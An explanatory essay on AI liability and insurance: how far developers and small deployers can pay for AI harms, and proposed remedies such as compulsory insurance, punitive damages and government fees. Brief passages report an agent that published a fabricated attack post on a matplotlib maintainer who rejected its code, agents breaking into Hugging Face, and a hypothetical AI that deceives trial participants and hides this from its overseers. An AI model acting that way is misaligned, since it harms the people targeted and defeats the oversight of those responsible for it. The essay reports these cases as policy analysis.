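Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also said its current insurance may not provide "sufficient coverage", Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Companies have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk to investors, so the warning is not a prediction, but it is consistent with the size of the insurance market. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, roughly the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay out,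 at $1.1 trillion. That money also has to back their policies on homes, cars and factories.

Policies also limit what an insurer pays per claim. In an example from Trout, a company has a limit of $5 million per claim, and a data breach affecting 100,000 customers leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million in total, because all the lawsuits arise from the same event. Existing policies almost always exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would apply to many of the catastrophes that people fear from AI.

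Smaller losses are more likely to be insured, at least for now. Few policies mention AI, so insurers may be covering its risks unintentionally, a problem they call "silent AI". Insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the losses seen so far, such as those caused by chatbots that invent facts. If a policy's wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

Trout found that more insurers added explicit AI exclusions in 2025, and cites a plan by Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the United States now needs public policies to help an AI insurance market develop. An exclusion leaves a company's liability unchanged but removes a source of money for the people the company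 harms.

### When more harm no longer costs the company more

The table shows how much Anthropic could pay towards harms of different sizes with the $122 billion it held in June. It leaves out insurance, other assets and other creditors.

| Harm for which the company is liable | Most it could pay | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
| $125 billion, the cost of Katrina | $122 billion | 98% |
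| $1 trillion | $122 billion | 12% |
| $16 trillion, the cost of COVID-19 to the US | $122 billion | 0.8% |

Anthropic could pay for the smallest of these harms in full, but it would be judgment-proof for those far above $122 billion. A precaution that reduced a $16 trillion disaster to a $1 trillion one would save other people $15 trillion, but the company would lose its $122 billion either way. Weil makes this point with his example of a million deaths, which would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance.

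For some harms, no court could award damages. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The same would be true of a disaster that stopped the legal system from functioning, even if many people survived. The company's money and insurance would make no difference in these cases. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the worst of those risks came about, its shareholders would never bear the cost of damages.

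The people who run an AI company would also die in such a disaster, which gives them a strong personal reason to avoid it. But that reason does not come from liability, and it reflects concern for their own lives and the people they care about, not for the billions of others at risk. It also depends on whether they believe the danger is real.

A risk is uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any insurer or court award to cover, because the company would be bankrupt or no court would be left. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) argues that liability can still discourage companies from taking such risks if smaller accidents happen first, since a court could then make a company pay for the larger danger it had created. This doesn't work if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

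### Small companies that use someone else's model

Trout applies his $20 billion test to companies that train their own models. Many companies rent a model and build a product around it, and they can be judgment-proof against claims for a tiny fraction of that amount.

Suppose a startup with $3 million in the bank rents a model and sells an agent that pays invoices for other businesses. A mistake in the startup's scaffold causes the agent to send $200 million to the wrong accounts, and nobody can recover the money. If the startup's insurance covers up to $5 million, the victims can collect at most $8 million, or 4% of their loss. The model's developer could easily pay the rest, but it owes nothing unless the law makes it liable too. In a negligence case, it would have a good defence because another company wrote the faulty software.

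A large and growing number of businesses depend on a few developers. Tully reports that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Some of those customers are presumably rich enough to pay for their own mistakes, but the developer's $122 billion is of little use to victims whose only valid claim is against a small customer.

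Insurance could help the startup's victims far more than the victims of a pandemic, because insurers can cover a $200 million loss. According to Trout, business clients commonly require AI companies to carry general liability and cyber insurance before buying from them. The new exclusions are therefore likely to matter most in cases like the startup's. A startup's policy may be worth more than everything else it owns, whereas a rich developer can pay for a moderately large accident even without insurance.

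### Whether limited assets are the main problem

Trout concludes that a shortage of assets is not the main reason to expect the largest developers to take too little care. This surprised him because it goes against his own earlier work and Weil's. He doubts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident.

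In his view, the race for market share matters more. Customers reward a company for stopping its models from inventing facts, but not for work on preventing a rare catastrophe, and a startup that spends time on such work may lose its investors to a faster rival. The leaders of these companies have also described advanced AI as a technology that will decide the future of humanity, which makes coming second look very bad.

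Trout supports this with reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and with OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which he takes as a sign that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. The survey is weak evidence for that because it measured experts' opinions, not companies' spending. The other examples fit his account better, but a company that expected to escape most of the damages might behave the same way.

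He also expects overconfidence in a young industry full of startups. This can weaken liability even when a company has plenty of money. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer can pay in full. The expected damages are $1 billion. If the developer's managers believe the chance is only 0.01%, they will put the expected damages at $10 million and reject many precautions that are worth buying.

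Friedman puts the judgment-proof problem first among three causes of underinvestment in safety, followed by the race between companies and the slow pace of regulation. He thinks the race makes the shortage of assets worse. He illustrates the pressure to compete with Musk's explanation for speeding up work on AI and robots after years of reluctance: "you can either be a spectator or a participant." Weil agrees that a winner-take-all race may distort companies' decisions, but he puts more weight on harms too large for any company to pay for, because liability for the harm itself cannot give companies enough reason to prevent them.

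Much of this disagreement arises because the writers consider harms of different sizes. Trout, who was asking how much insurance could improve companies' behaviour, chose $20 billion because that is about the most insurance could cover. Friedman considers harms of between $125 billion and $16 trillion, and Weil considers a million deaths or human extinction. A company can easily pay for a $20 billion harm and still be judgment-proof for the larger ones.

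Trout also objects that the standard model counts only the assets a company has today and ignores the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. Those profits matter a great deal for a company whose market value is more than ten times its cash. Anthropic's shareholders could lose $1.5 trillion, even if victims could collect only a small part of that. This gives shareholders a reason to prevent a $125 billion disaster that would use up the company's cash. But $1.5 trillion is only about 9% of the cost of COVID-19, so the company would still have too little to lose from a disaster of that size.

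Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he states that it did not fund the research. His wider conclusion serves the company's interests, since he recommends requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer. His finding about limited assets does not obviously serve them, because it weakens a familiar argument for compulsory insurance.

On the evidence from late 2026, he is right that the richest developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, and his case is stronger now that Anthropic is among them. Friedman and Weil are right about harms in the trillions. For a startup that rents its model, limited assets are a serious problem even when the harm is far smaller than what most people would call a catastrophe.

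## Proposals for harm that exceeds the defendant's assets

Insurance could cover a $200 million mistake by the startup with $3 million, but not a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the two need different remedies. Suppose a developer that holds $122 billion, as Anthropic did in June 2026, releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose only what it has, so it expects to pay $12.2 million. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make someone take the other $87.8 million into account.

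### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A government can bar a company from a dangerous activity unless it owns a minimum amount of assets or carries enough liability insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that a well-chosen insurance requirement is better than an asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but may be better or worse if they can't.

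The company in the earlier example has $20 million, and its agents have a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident. It has no reason of its own to buy the $0.5 million checks. If the law requires it to insure against the full harm and the insurer can verify the checks, the company will install them, because they reduce a fair premium by $0.8 million.

If the insurer can't verify the checks, the premium is the same with or without them. A fully insured company loses nothing in an accident, so it skips the checks, and the insurer charges $1 million. Even a company with $80 million, which would have bought the checks without insurance, now skips them. Compulsory insurance therefore makes some companies less careful, though the premium still stops companies from running agents that are worth less than $1 million to them.

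Most of the laws that Shavell examined let a company count its own assets towards the required total and insure only the shortfall. The company then still risks losing its own money, less the premium. In one of his examples, a person with $200,000 faces a possible liability of $1 million and pays a $30,000 premium. The person then has only $170,000 to lose, and so takes less care than before.

A minimum-asset rule does not weaken care in this way, because nobody takes over the company's risk. But it excludes companies with few assets, including some that ought to take part. If the agents were worth $5 million to the company with $20 million, society would gain from them even without the checks, since the expected harm is only $1 million. A $100 million minimum would still shut the company down. Shavell proves that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm, because a company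 whose assets fall just short of the harm already behaves almost as it should, and excluding it would do more harm than good.

Compulsory insurance can also exclude people who can't afford the premium. Shavell thinks this matters less for businesses, which may be able to borrow against their expected profits. It could still exclude the startup, which has $3 million in the bank. Trout reports that insurance for technology companies' errors typically costs between 0.3% and 3% of the policy limit. At those rates, $200 million of cover would cost between $0.6 million and $6 million.

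### Can insurers tell a careful AI company from a careless one?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers can make AI safer. They cite insurance against hacking and data breaches. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to help that market grow, in the hope that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. The market grew, but most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays about the same as before. Insurers rely on long questionnaires, from which they may learn that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly.

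Insurers also knew too little about the risk of cyberattacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. The lawyers whom insurers appoint after an attack sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because claimants could use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI systems to be even harder to assess, and would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports.

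Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have started to learn, and now scan their customers' systems continuously and require some protections, such as a second login step. He adds that even a crude premium that rises with the scale of a business discourages companies from doing too much of something dangerous.

He also points out that nuclear insurers priced rare disasters well with very little data. By the 1970s, they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. This is good evidence that people with money at stake can forecast a rare accident, but weaker evidence that they could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, since a reactor runs for decades and a developer may replace its model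 within months. So far, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument about care, and Trout is right about activity.

Even imperfect insurers can improve on the alternatives. Under several American proposals, AI developers would choose and pay private organisations to certify their safety. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, warns that the most lenient certifiers would win the most business, as happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that is too lenient, by contrast, has to pay the resulting claims. Insurers lose this reason to be strict if nobody can win a claim, and Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they create unless it is backed by liability.

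### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

Trout opposes a general insurance requirement for AI companies. He expects that if many developers and deployers each had to carry about $100 million of cover, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them and learn about other risks only as claims came in. The largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent.

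He would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, including the infrastructure failures and biological or nuclear harms that insurers normally exclude. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, which is an insurer it owns itself. Insurers told him that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for a premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail above $500 million. The developers could then form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association. The American nuclear industry has an insurer of each type.

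The richest developers could afford a $2 billion insurance policy, which would cost $200 million a year even if the premium were 10% of the limit. But that limit is very small compared with the harm a catastrophe could cause. If a developer eliminated a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, expected harm would fall by $100 million. Its insurer's expected claims would fall by only $200,000, because the policy pays at most $2 billion.

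Weil accepts that an insurer would be judgment-proof too, and proposes insurance only for harms that private capital can cover. He argues that the precautions that prevent those harms often prevent the uninsurable ones as well. He thinks the worst disasters would involve weakened safeguards and failed containment, as July's Hugging Face attack did.

For a developer with $122 billion, another $2 billion would barely increase what victims could collect. The main benefit would be that an outside institution would have its own reasons to inspect the developer and study how a catastrophe might happen. Trout's mandate would not help the startup's victims, because it doesn't cover small deployers or misdirected payments.

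Investors could supply more money than insurers can. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay interest in normal years but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster occurs.

### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that could have happened but didn't. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil wants courts to award them whenever a small accident reveals that the developer was risking a much larger one.

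Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. He would award each participant another $20 million, so that the developer pays the full $2 billion.

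Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for the award to one claimant:

**punitive damages = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)**

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how closely the claimant's accident is connected to those catastrophes, and EA is the average of that measure across compensable accidents. If only one kind of accident is possible, EP ÷ EA is 1.

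For the model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, N is $100 million. Suppose the same conduct also has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident. CT is then 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. If the accident happens, the victims' combined loss is 100 times CT, so they receive 100 times N, or $10 billion. The award has to be that large because the developer has only a 1% chance of paying it, and its expected payment must equal N.

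The clinical trial example leaves out this step. An award of $2 billion would be correct only if the small accident had been certain to happen. If its chance was 1%, the developer would expect to pay $20 million for a $2 billion risk, and the correct award would be $200 billion. Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm a system has done, which would lead to the smaller award and the weaker incentive.

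**The award may exceed the developer's assets.** Anthropic could have paid $10 billion in June 2026, but not $200 billion. The rarer the small accident, the larger the award must be. If the small accident were as unlikely as the catastrophe, at 1 in 10,000, the victims of a $10 million accident would have to receive $1 trillion. Extinction produces even larger sums. The interviewer in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* says American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected harm of $80 billion, before any adjustment for how rarely the developer would have to pay.

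American law would probably not allow a punitive award of $10 billion, which is 1,000 times the victims' loss. The Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the constitutional right to due process. At nine times the loss, the award would be $90 million, and the developer would expect to pay $0.9 million for a $100 million risk. Weil says that some precedents support higher multiples, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. The limit on the ratio is harder to change, because a statute cannot remove a constitutional limit.

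**A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen.** If it put the chance at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion. Weil suggests that safety researchers could help by testing models. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of being able to cause a particular disaster, and a 0.1% chance of causing it if able, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. He also argues that regulators need such estimates, and have to make them before an accident has revealed anything about the system.

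Weil said on AXRP that juries could be inaccurate as long as they did not consistently err in one direction. That is true only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of all juries would award $1 billion and half $19 billion. The average award would be correct, but a developer with $5 billion would pay only $3 billion on average.

Preventing the small accident must also reduce the large risk, and Weil uses EP and EA to account for how much it does. If precautions that halve the expected harm from an accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, he sets the accident's value at 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, he sets it at 0.2, and the accident's victims receive a smaller share of the punitive damages. The developer's total expected payment stays the same unless it reduces the risk of catastrophe. But a developer that eliminates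 small accidents altogether pays nothing, however large the remaining risk, because nobody can sue it.

A system that hid its aims until it could do enormous damage would also give no warning. Weil acknowledges both problems but sees no strong reason to think either is likely. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, is more doubtful. He thinks developers would learn little from such unpredictable awards about which risks to reduce, and that some would rather spend the money on lawyers than on safety.

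The proposal would also give enormous sums to people who had suffered ordinary losses. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) discusses paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund instead.

### Making rivals pay what the developer cannot

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. He models this on the guaranty associations through which American insurers cover the policies of a failed competitor.

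Each company's share of the unpaid damages would depend on how risky the company is. Suppose a developer owes $200 billion and can pay $120 billion. If a formula assigns its four rivals 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the remaining $80 billion, they would pay $32 billion, $24 billion, $16 billion and $8 billion. A rival that lowered its share from 40% to 30% would save $8 billion, which gives it a reason to become safer.

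Friedman suggests measuring riskiness by the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These figures mostly measure how big a company is. A developer that spends a year improving its safeguards won't necessarily use less computing power or earn less, so its share might not fall. Cyber insurers made the same compromise when they based premiums on revenue. To reward care, the formula would have to include something harder to measure, such as the results of safety tests.

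Companies might take more risks if their rivals had to pay for the consequences. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has paid all it can. That company would have as much to lose as it does now, but no more, so any extra safety would have to come from its rivals, who would have a reason to watch it, share safety research with it and press it to be careful.

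Friedman doesn't want to bankrupt every company that causes a catastrophe, since one of them might be close to an important safety discovery. Rival developers could instead start paying once the damages exceed a fixed sum, or when a public authority decides they should. To limit the extra moral hazard, he suggests treating their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay. He also argues that moral hazard already exists, because the public bears whatever a bankrupt company cannot pay. Rivals are better placed than the public to notice recklessness and object to it.

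It is less clear whether they could do much about it, because AI companies guard their plans closely and antitrust law could hinder joint safety agreements. Friedman would add an antitrust exemption to the statute, similar to the one Amodei requested. He also points out that the scheme depends on effective liability law, because rivals owe nothing unless a court first holds the responsible company liable.

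Sharing the excess among developers would also leave the largest harms mostly uncompensated. Five developers with $122 billion each could together pay $610 billion, which is 61% of a $1 trillion catastrophe but less than 4% of the cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

### Paying the government in advance

Trout proposes that developers pay for the risk of catastrophe before they create it. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and the probabilities would come from a survey of experts. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million.

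Under Weil's punitive damages, a developer's expected payment for this risk would also be $100 million, but as a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. Far more companies could afford the fee than a $10 billion award, and the fee would be due even if no small accident happened first.

Experts may have little reason to think hard about such a survey or answer it honestly, and the developers among them would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, for example if 30% choose "1 in 1,000" when the group expected only 15% to do so. An expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's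 fee, and heavily fine experts who coordinate.

The method can make experts report what they believe, but those beliefs may still be wrong, and experts disagree widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. That question was about AI in general, and the chance that one training run leads to a disaster may be even harder to judge.

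Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. In his sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Two developers training equally large models would then pay the same fee even if one had much better safeguards. Unless the experts also judged each company's safeguards, the fee would discourage large training runs without rewarding care.

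Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. The government adds the square roots of all the private contributions to a project and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If four developers contribute $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer contributes $4 million, the government pays nothing. Safety research often helps a company's competitors as much as the company itself, so companies would spend too little on it without a subsidy.

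### The nuclear precedent

The United States adopted an earlier version of government insurance in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when private insurers were unwilling to cover nuclear power plants by themselves. The Act required nuclear operators to buy insurance and limited their liability, leaving the public to bear the cost of harm above the limit. It now also requires the operators of all licensed reactors to contribute after an accident at any one of them. Weil cites this requirement as a precedent for shared residual liability.

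The government also charged operators a fee for its promise to pay. According to Trout, it calculated the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely. Private nuclear insurers did more to reward safety. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums based on what the inspectors find.

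Weil opposes copying the Act for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can rely on rules even if operators are not liable for the worst accidents. Nobody yet knows how to do this for a very capable AI system, so he wants developers to bear as much of the risk as possible to keep them looking for a way. Trout is less worried about a limit on liability, provided it is high, because he doubts that liability above a certain level makes companies more careful.

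A cap on liability could easily weaken a rich developer's incentive to avoid harm. If Congress capped liability at $20 billion, a developer with $122 billion in assets would expect to pay $2 million for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, instead of $12.2 million without the cap. It would need to pay a fee of at least $10.2 million to restore the incentive it has now.

### Which remedies work before a disaster

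The table applies the proposals to that same risk, which has an expected harm of $100 million. It assumes that the developer has $122 billion, a court would hold it liable, and all the probabilities are correct.

| Remedy | When somebody pays | Expected payment for this risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | After the catastrophe | $12.2 million |
| A $2 billion insurance policy at a fair price | Before | $0.2 million in premiums, on top of ordinary damages |
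| Punitive damages of $10 billion | After a smaller accident | $100 million |
| Punitive damages of nine times the victims' loss | After a smaller accident | $0.9 million |
| Shared residual liability among five equally rich developers | After the catastrophe | $12.2 million from the developer and $48.8 million from its rivals |
| Government fee | Before | $100 million |

Ordinary damages and shared residual liability cannot deter a catastrophe that leaves no courts or no survivors. Insurance premiums and government fees would still influence developers, because developers pay them beforehand. Punitive damages could also work, but only if a smaller accident came first and left time for a lawsuit.

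A fee is therefore most useful for discouraging the worst disasters, provided the government can estimate the risk and adjust the fee for safety. It is less useful for compensating victims of a disaster that people survive, because taxpayers have to pay them if the government has already spent the fees on research. Insurance and shared residual liability would both provide private money for compensation, and Friedman notes that a government could combine them by making rivals pay only what insurance does not cover.

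A country that charges much higher fees than others may also drive developers abroad. Weil raises this concern about strict liability rules and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

Only compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements would do much about the startup that rents its model and misdirects $200 million, because the other proposals apply to companies that train the most advanced models. An insurance requirement for deployers would resemble the rule that Texas drillers must post bonds, but a regulator would first have to find the deployers, which would be hard because anyone with a credit card can rent an AI agent.

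## Deployers who cannot be found or are not worth suing

The state cannot make deployers buy insurance if it does not know who they are, and victims will struggle to sue them for the same reason. In February 2026, an AI agent attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software matplotlib, and he did not know who had deployed it.

The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human who understands any new code to take part in submitting it. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he writes that the agent then searched the internet for information about him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that was already on hundreds of thousands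 of personal computers, so no company could simply switch it off.

The deployer later came forward, but anonymously. According to a further post by Shambaugh, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reprinted, the deployer called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They had told the agent to answer comments without asking first. They had given it its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it did. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

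Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the deployer directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The difference would matter in court, because a person who ordered the attack acted deliberately, while one who left the agent unsupervised was at most careless. But a claimant would first have to find the deployer. American claimants can sue an unnamed person and ask the court to make a website disclose the account holder's details, though an account created for an agent may reveal little. Shambaugh found clues to the deployer's location but chose not to publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

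### Escaping a claim and being unable to pay it

Legal economists call a defendant who can't be found or isn't worth suing a "disappearing defendant", after Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983). For two decades, they used that term and "judgment-proof" almost interchangeably. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed distinguishing the two in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. A disappearing defendant sometimes escapes liability altogether because nobody can find them, the cause is hard to prove or the claim is too small to bring. A judgment-proof defendant is liable but can't pay in full.

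A deployer who might escape identification expects to pay a fraction of the harm, while a deployer with little money pays at most what it has. Suppose an agent causes $1 million of harm. A rich deployer whom victims identify one time in four expects to pay $250,000, and so does a deployer with only $250,000 whom victims always identify. If the harm doubles, the rich deployer's expected payment rises to $500,000, while the other's stays at $250,000.

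Limited assets and a chance of not being identified can together lead a company to skip a precaution that it would take if it faced only one of these problems. The shutdown system in the earlier example costs $0.5 million and reduces the harm from an accident with a 1% chance of happening from $100 million to $30 million. Under strict liability, a company with $82 million buys the system if victims are certain to identify the company, because the system and the remaining damages cost $0.8 million on average, compared with $0.82 million without the system. If the company has a 10% chance of escaping, the average cost is $0.77 million with the system and about $0.74 million without it, so the company skips it. With the same chance of escaping, a company that could pay the full $100 million would still buy the system, because skipping it would cost $0.9 million on average.

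Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also weaken the case for negligence as a remedy. The $0.5 million checks cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 1% to 0.2%, and a company that skipped them can argue that the remaining accidents would have happened anyway. That argument reduces the incentive to buy the checks, which had seemed stronger under negligence because a company that bought them would owe nothing for those accidents.

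If courts can tell which accidents those are, the careless company pays only for the other 0.8 percentage points, and negligence loses its advantage. A rich company then buys the checks only if its chance of being held liable is above 62.5%, as under strict liability, instead of 50%. A company that victims always find but that has limited assets buys them under negligence only if its assets exceed $62.5 million, instead of $50 million.

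### Multiplying the damages

If some defendants escape, courts can restore deterrence by charging more to those who don't. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive damages only when a defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should then be:

**total damages = harm ÷ chance of being held liable**

If courts hold one deployer in four liable, they need to award $4 million for a $1 million harm, of which $3 million is punitive. A deployer who can pay the award then has an expected payment of $1 million, equal to the harm.

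The table shows how much deployers with less money would pay on average after a $1 million harm, given a one in four chance of being held liable.

| Deployer's assets | Award of $1 million | Award of $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $1 million | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $2 million | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| $4 million | $250,000 | $1 million |

The larger award has no effect on a person with $200,000, who could not have paid the smaller one, or on the deployer with $1 million, who could have paid for the harm exactly. The multiplier works best against a rich company that is good at hiding its mistakes. A private person running an agent at home may be just as hard to find and have far fewer assets.

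American law limits the multiplier too. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so total damages can be about ten times the harm. That is enough for deployers whom courts hold liable one time in ten, but those held liable less often would need to face a larger award than the Constitution probably allows. Polinsky and Shavell also note a tension between their principle and the law's emphasis on how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was. A deployer who was merely careless might owe no punitive damages, even if they were hard to find.

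The multiplier also does not help most victims. If three in four deployers escape liability, their victims receive nothing, and the remaining victims receive four times their losses.

### Why private deployers are hard to reach

A victim can often see what an agent did but not who was running it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain that the evidence is split between parties. The operator of the website under attack can see the agent's actions and network traffic. The company hosting the model has logs that connect each request to an account, but can't see what the agent did with the answers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face could not tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible, and the connection emerged only when the two companies' investigations met.

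Investigators can usually solve a single case by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues think the difficulty is doing this for many incidents, since each needs its own investigation and agents can cause incidents much faster than people can trace them.

When a deployer downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs it on their own computer, no hosting company has logs of its use. Most capable agents are not yet run this way. Running a strong model at home takes money and skill, and even serious attackers often use hosted models. For example, a suspected Chinese state group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company also leaves a record with that company.

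A deployer may also live abroad. A judgment from an American court is not automatically enforceable in another country, so the victim may have to bring a second case where the deployer keeps their money.

Even a deployer who lives nearby and gives their real name may not be worth suing. Gilles (2006), in *The Judgment-Proof Society*, argues that most Americans are judgment-proof against most claims large enough to bring, mainly because of legal protections rather than poverty. State and federal rules protect much of their income, homes, trusts and retirement savings from people they have injured, and bankruptcy can cancel many of their debts. So a deployer with a comfortable house and a pension may have very little that a court can take.

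Liability insurance would make such a person worth suing, but it almost always excludes intentional wrongs. If Shambaugh's attacker had ordered the post, an insurer would probably have refused to pay. Standard American home insurance also covers mainly bodily injury and property damage, while an agent working online is more likely to lose somebody's money or damage their reputation.

The cost of a lawsuit can also make a deployer not worth suing. American injury lawyers typically take a third of what the victim recovers and nothing if the case fails. As Gilles points out, a claim is therefore worth a lawyer's time only if it is at least three times the expected cost of winning and collecting. He estimated in 2006 that claims below about $5,000 were usually too small, and many law firms turned down medical malpractice claims under $100,000 because those cases are complicated. Victims can represent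 themselves in small claims courts, but he thinks most people with small injuries don't.

Suppose an agent causes $60,000 of damage, and a lawyer who takes a third of any recovery would have to spend $15,000 to find and sue the deployer. If success is certain, the fee is $20,000 and the case is worth taking. If most of the $15,000 goes on a search that has only an even chance of finding the deployer, the expected fee falls to $10,000. If the deployer is easy to find but can pay only $20,000, the fee is less than $7,000. In either of the last two cases, the lawyer would sensibly decline, and the deployer would pay nothing.

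### Moving the claim up to the developer

If the person who caused the harm cannot be found or cannot pay, the law could let victims sue the company that supplied the model. In an analogous thought experiment, a man with no money buys a gun and shoots a dozen people. The law could make the shooter pay, or the shop that sold him the gun, or the manufacturer.

If all the parties could pay and could bargain with each other at no cost, the choice of whom to hold liable would make little difference to safety, an idea economists associate with Ronald Coase. A shop that had to pay for shootings could require every buyer to carry insurance. Insurers would charge dangerous customers more or turn them away, so the shop's liability would still influence buyers. Making only the shooter liable doesn't have this effect, because he has no money to lose and so no reason to insure.

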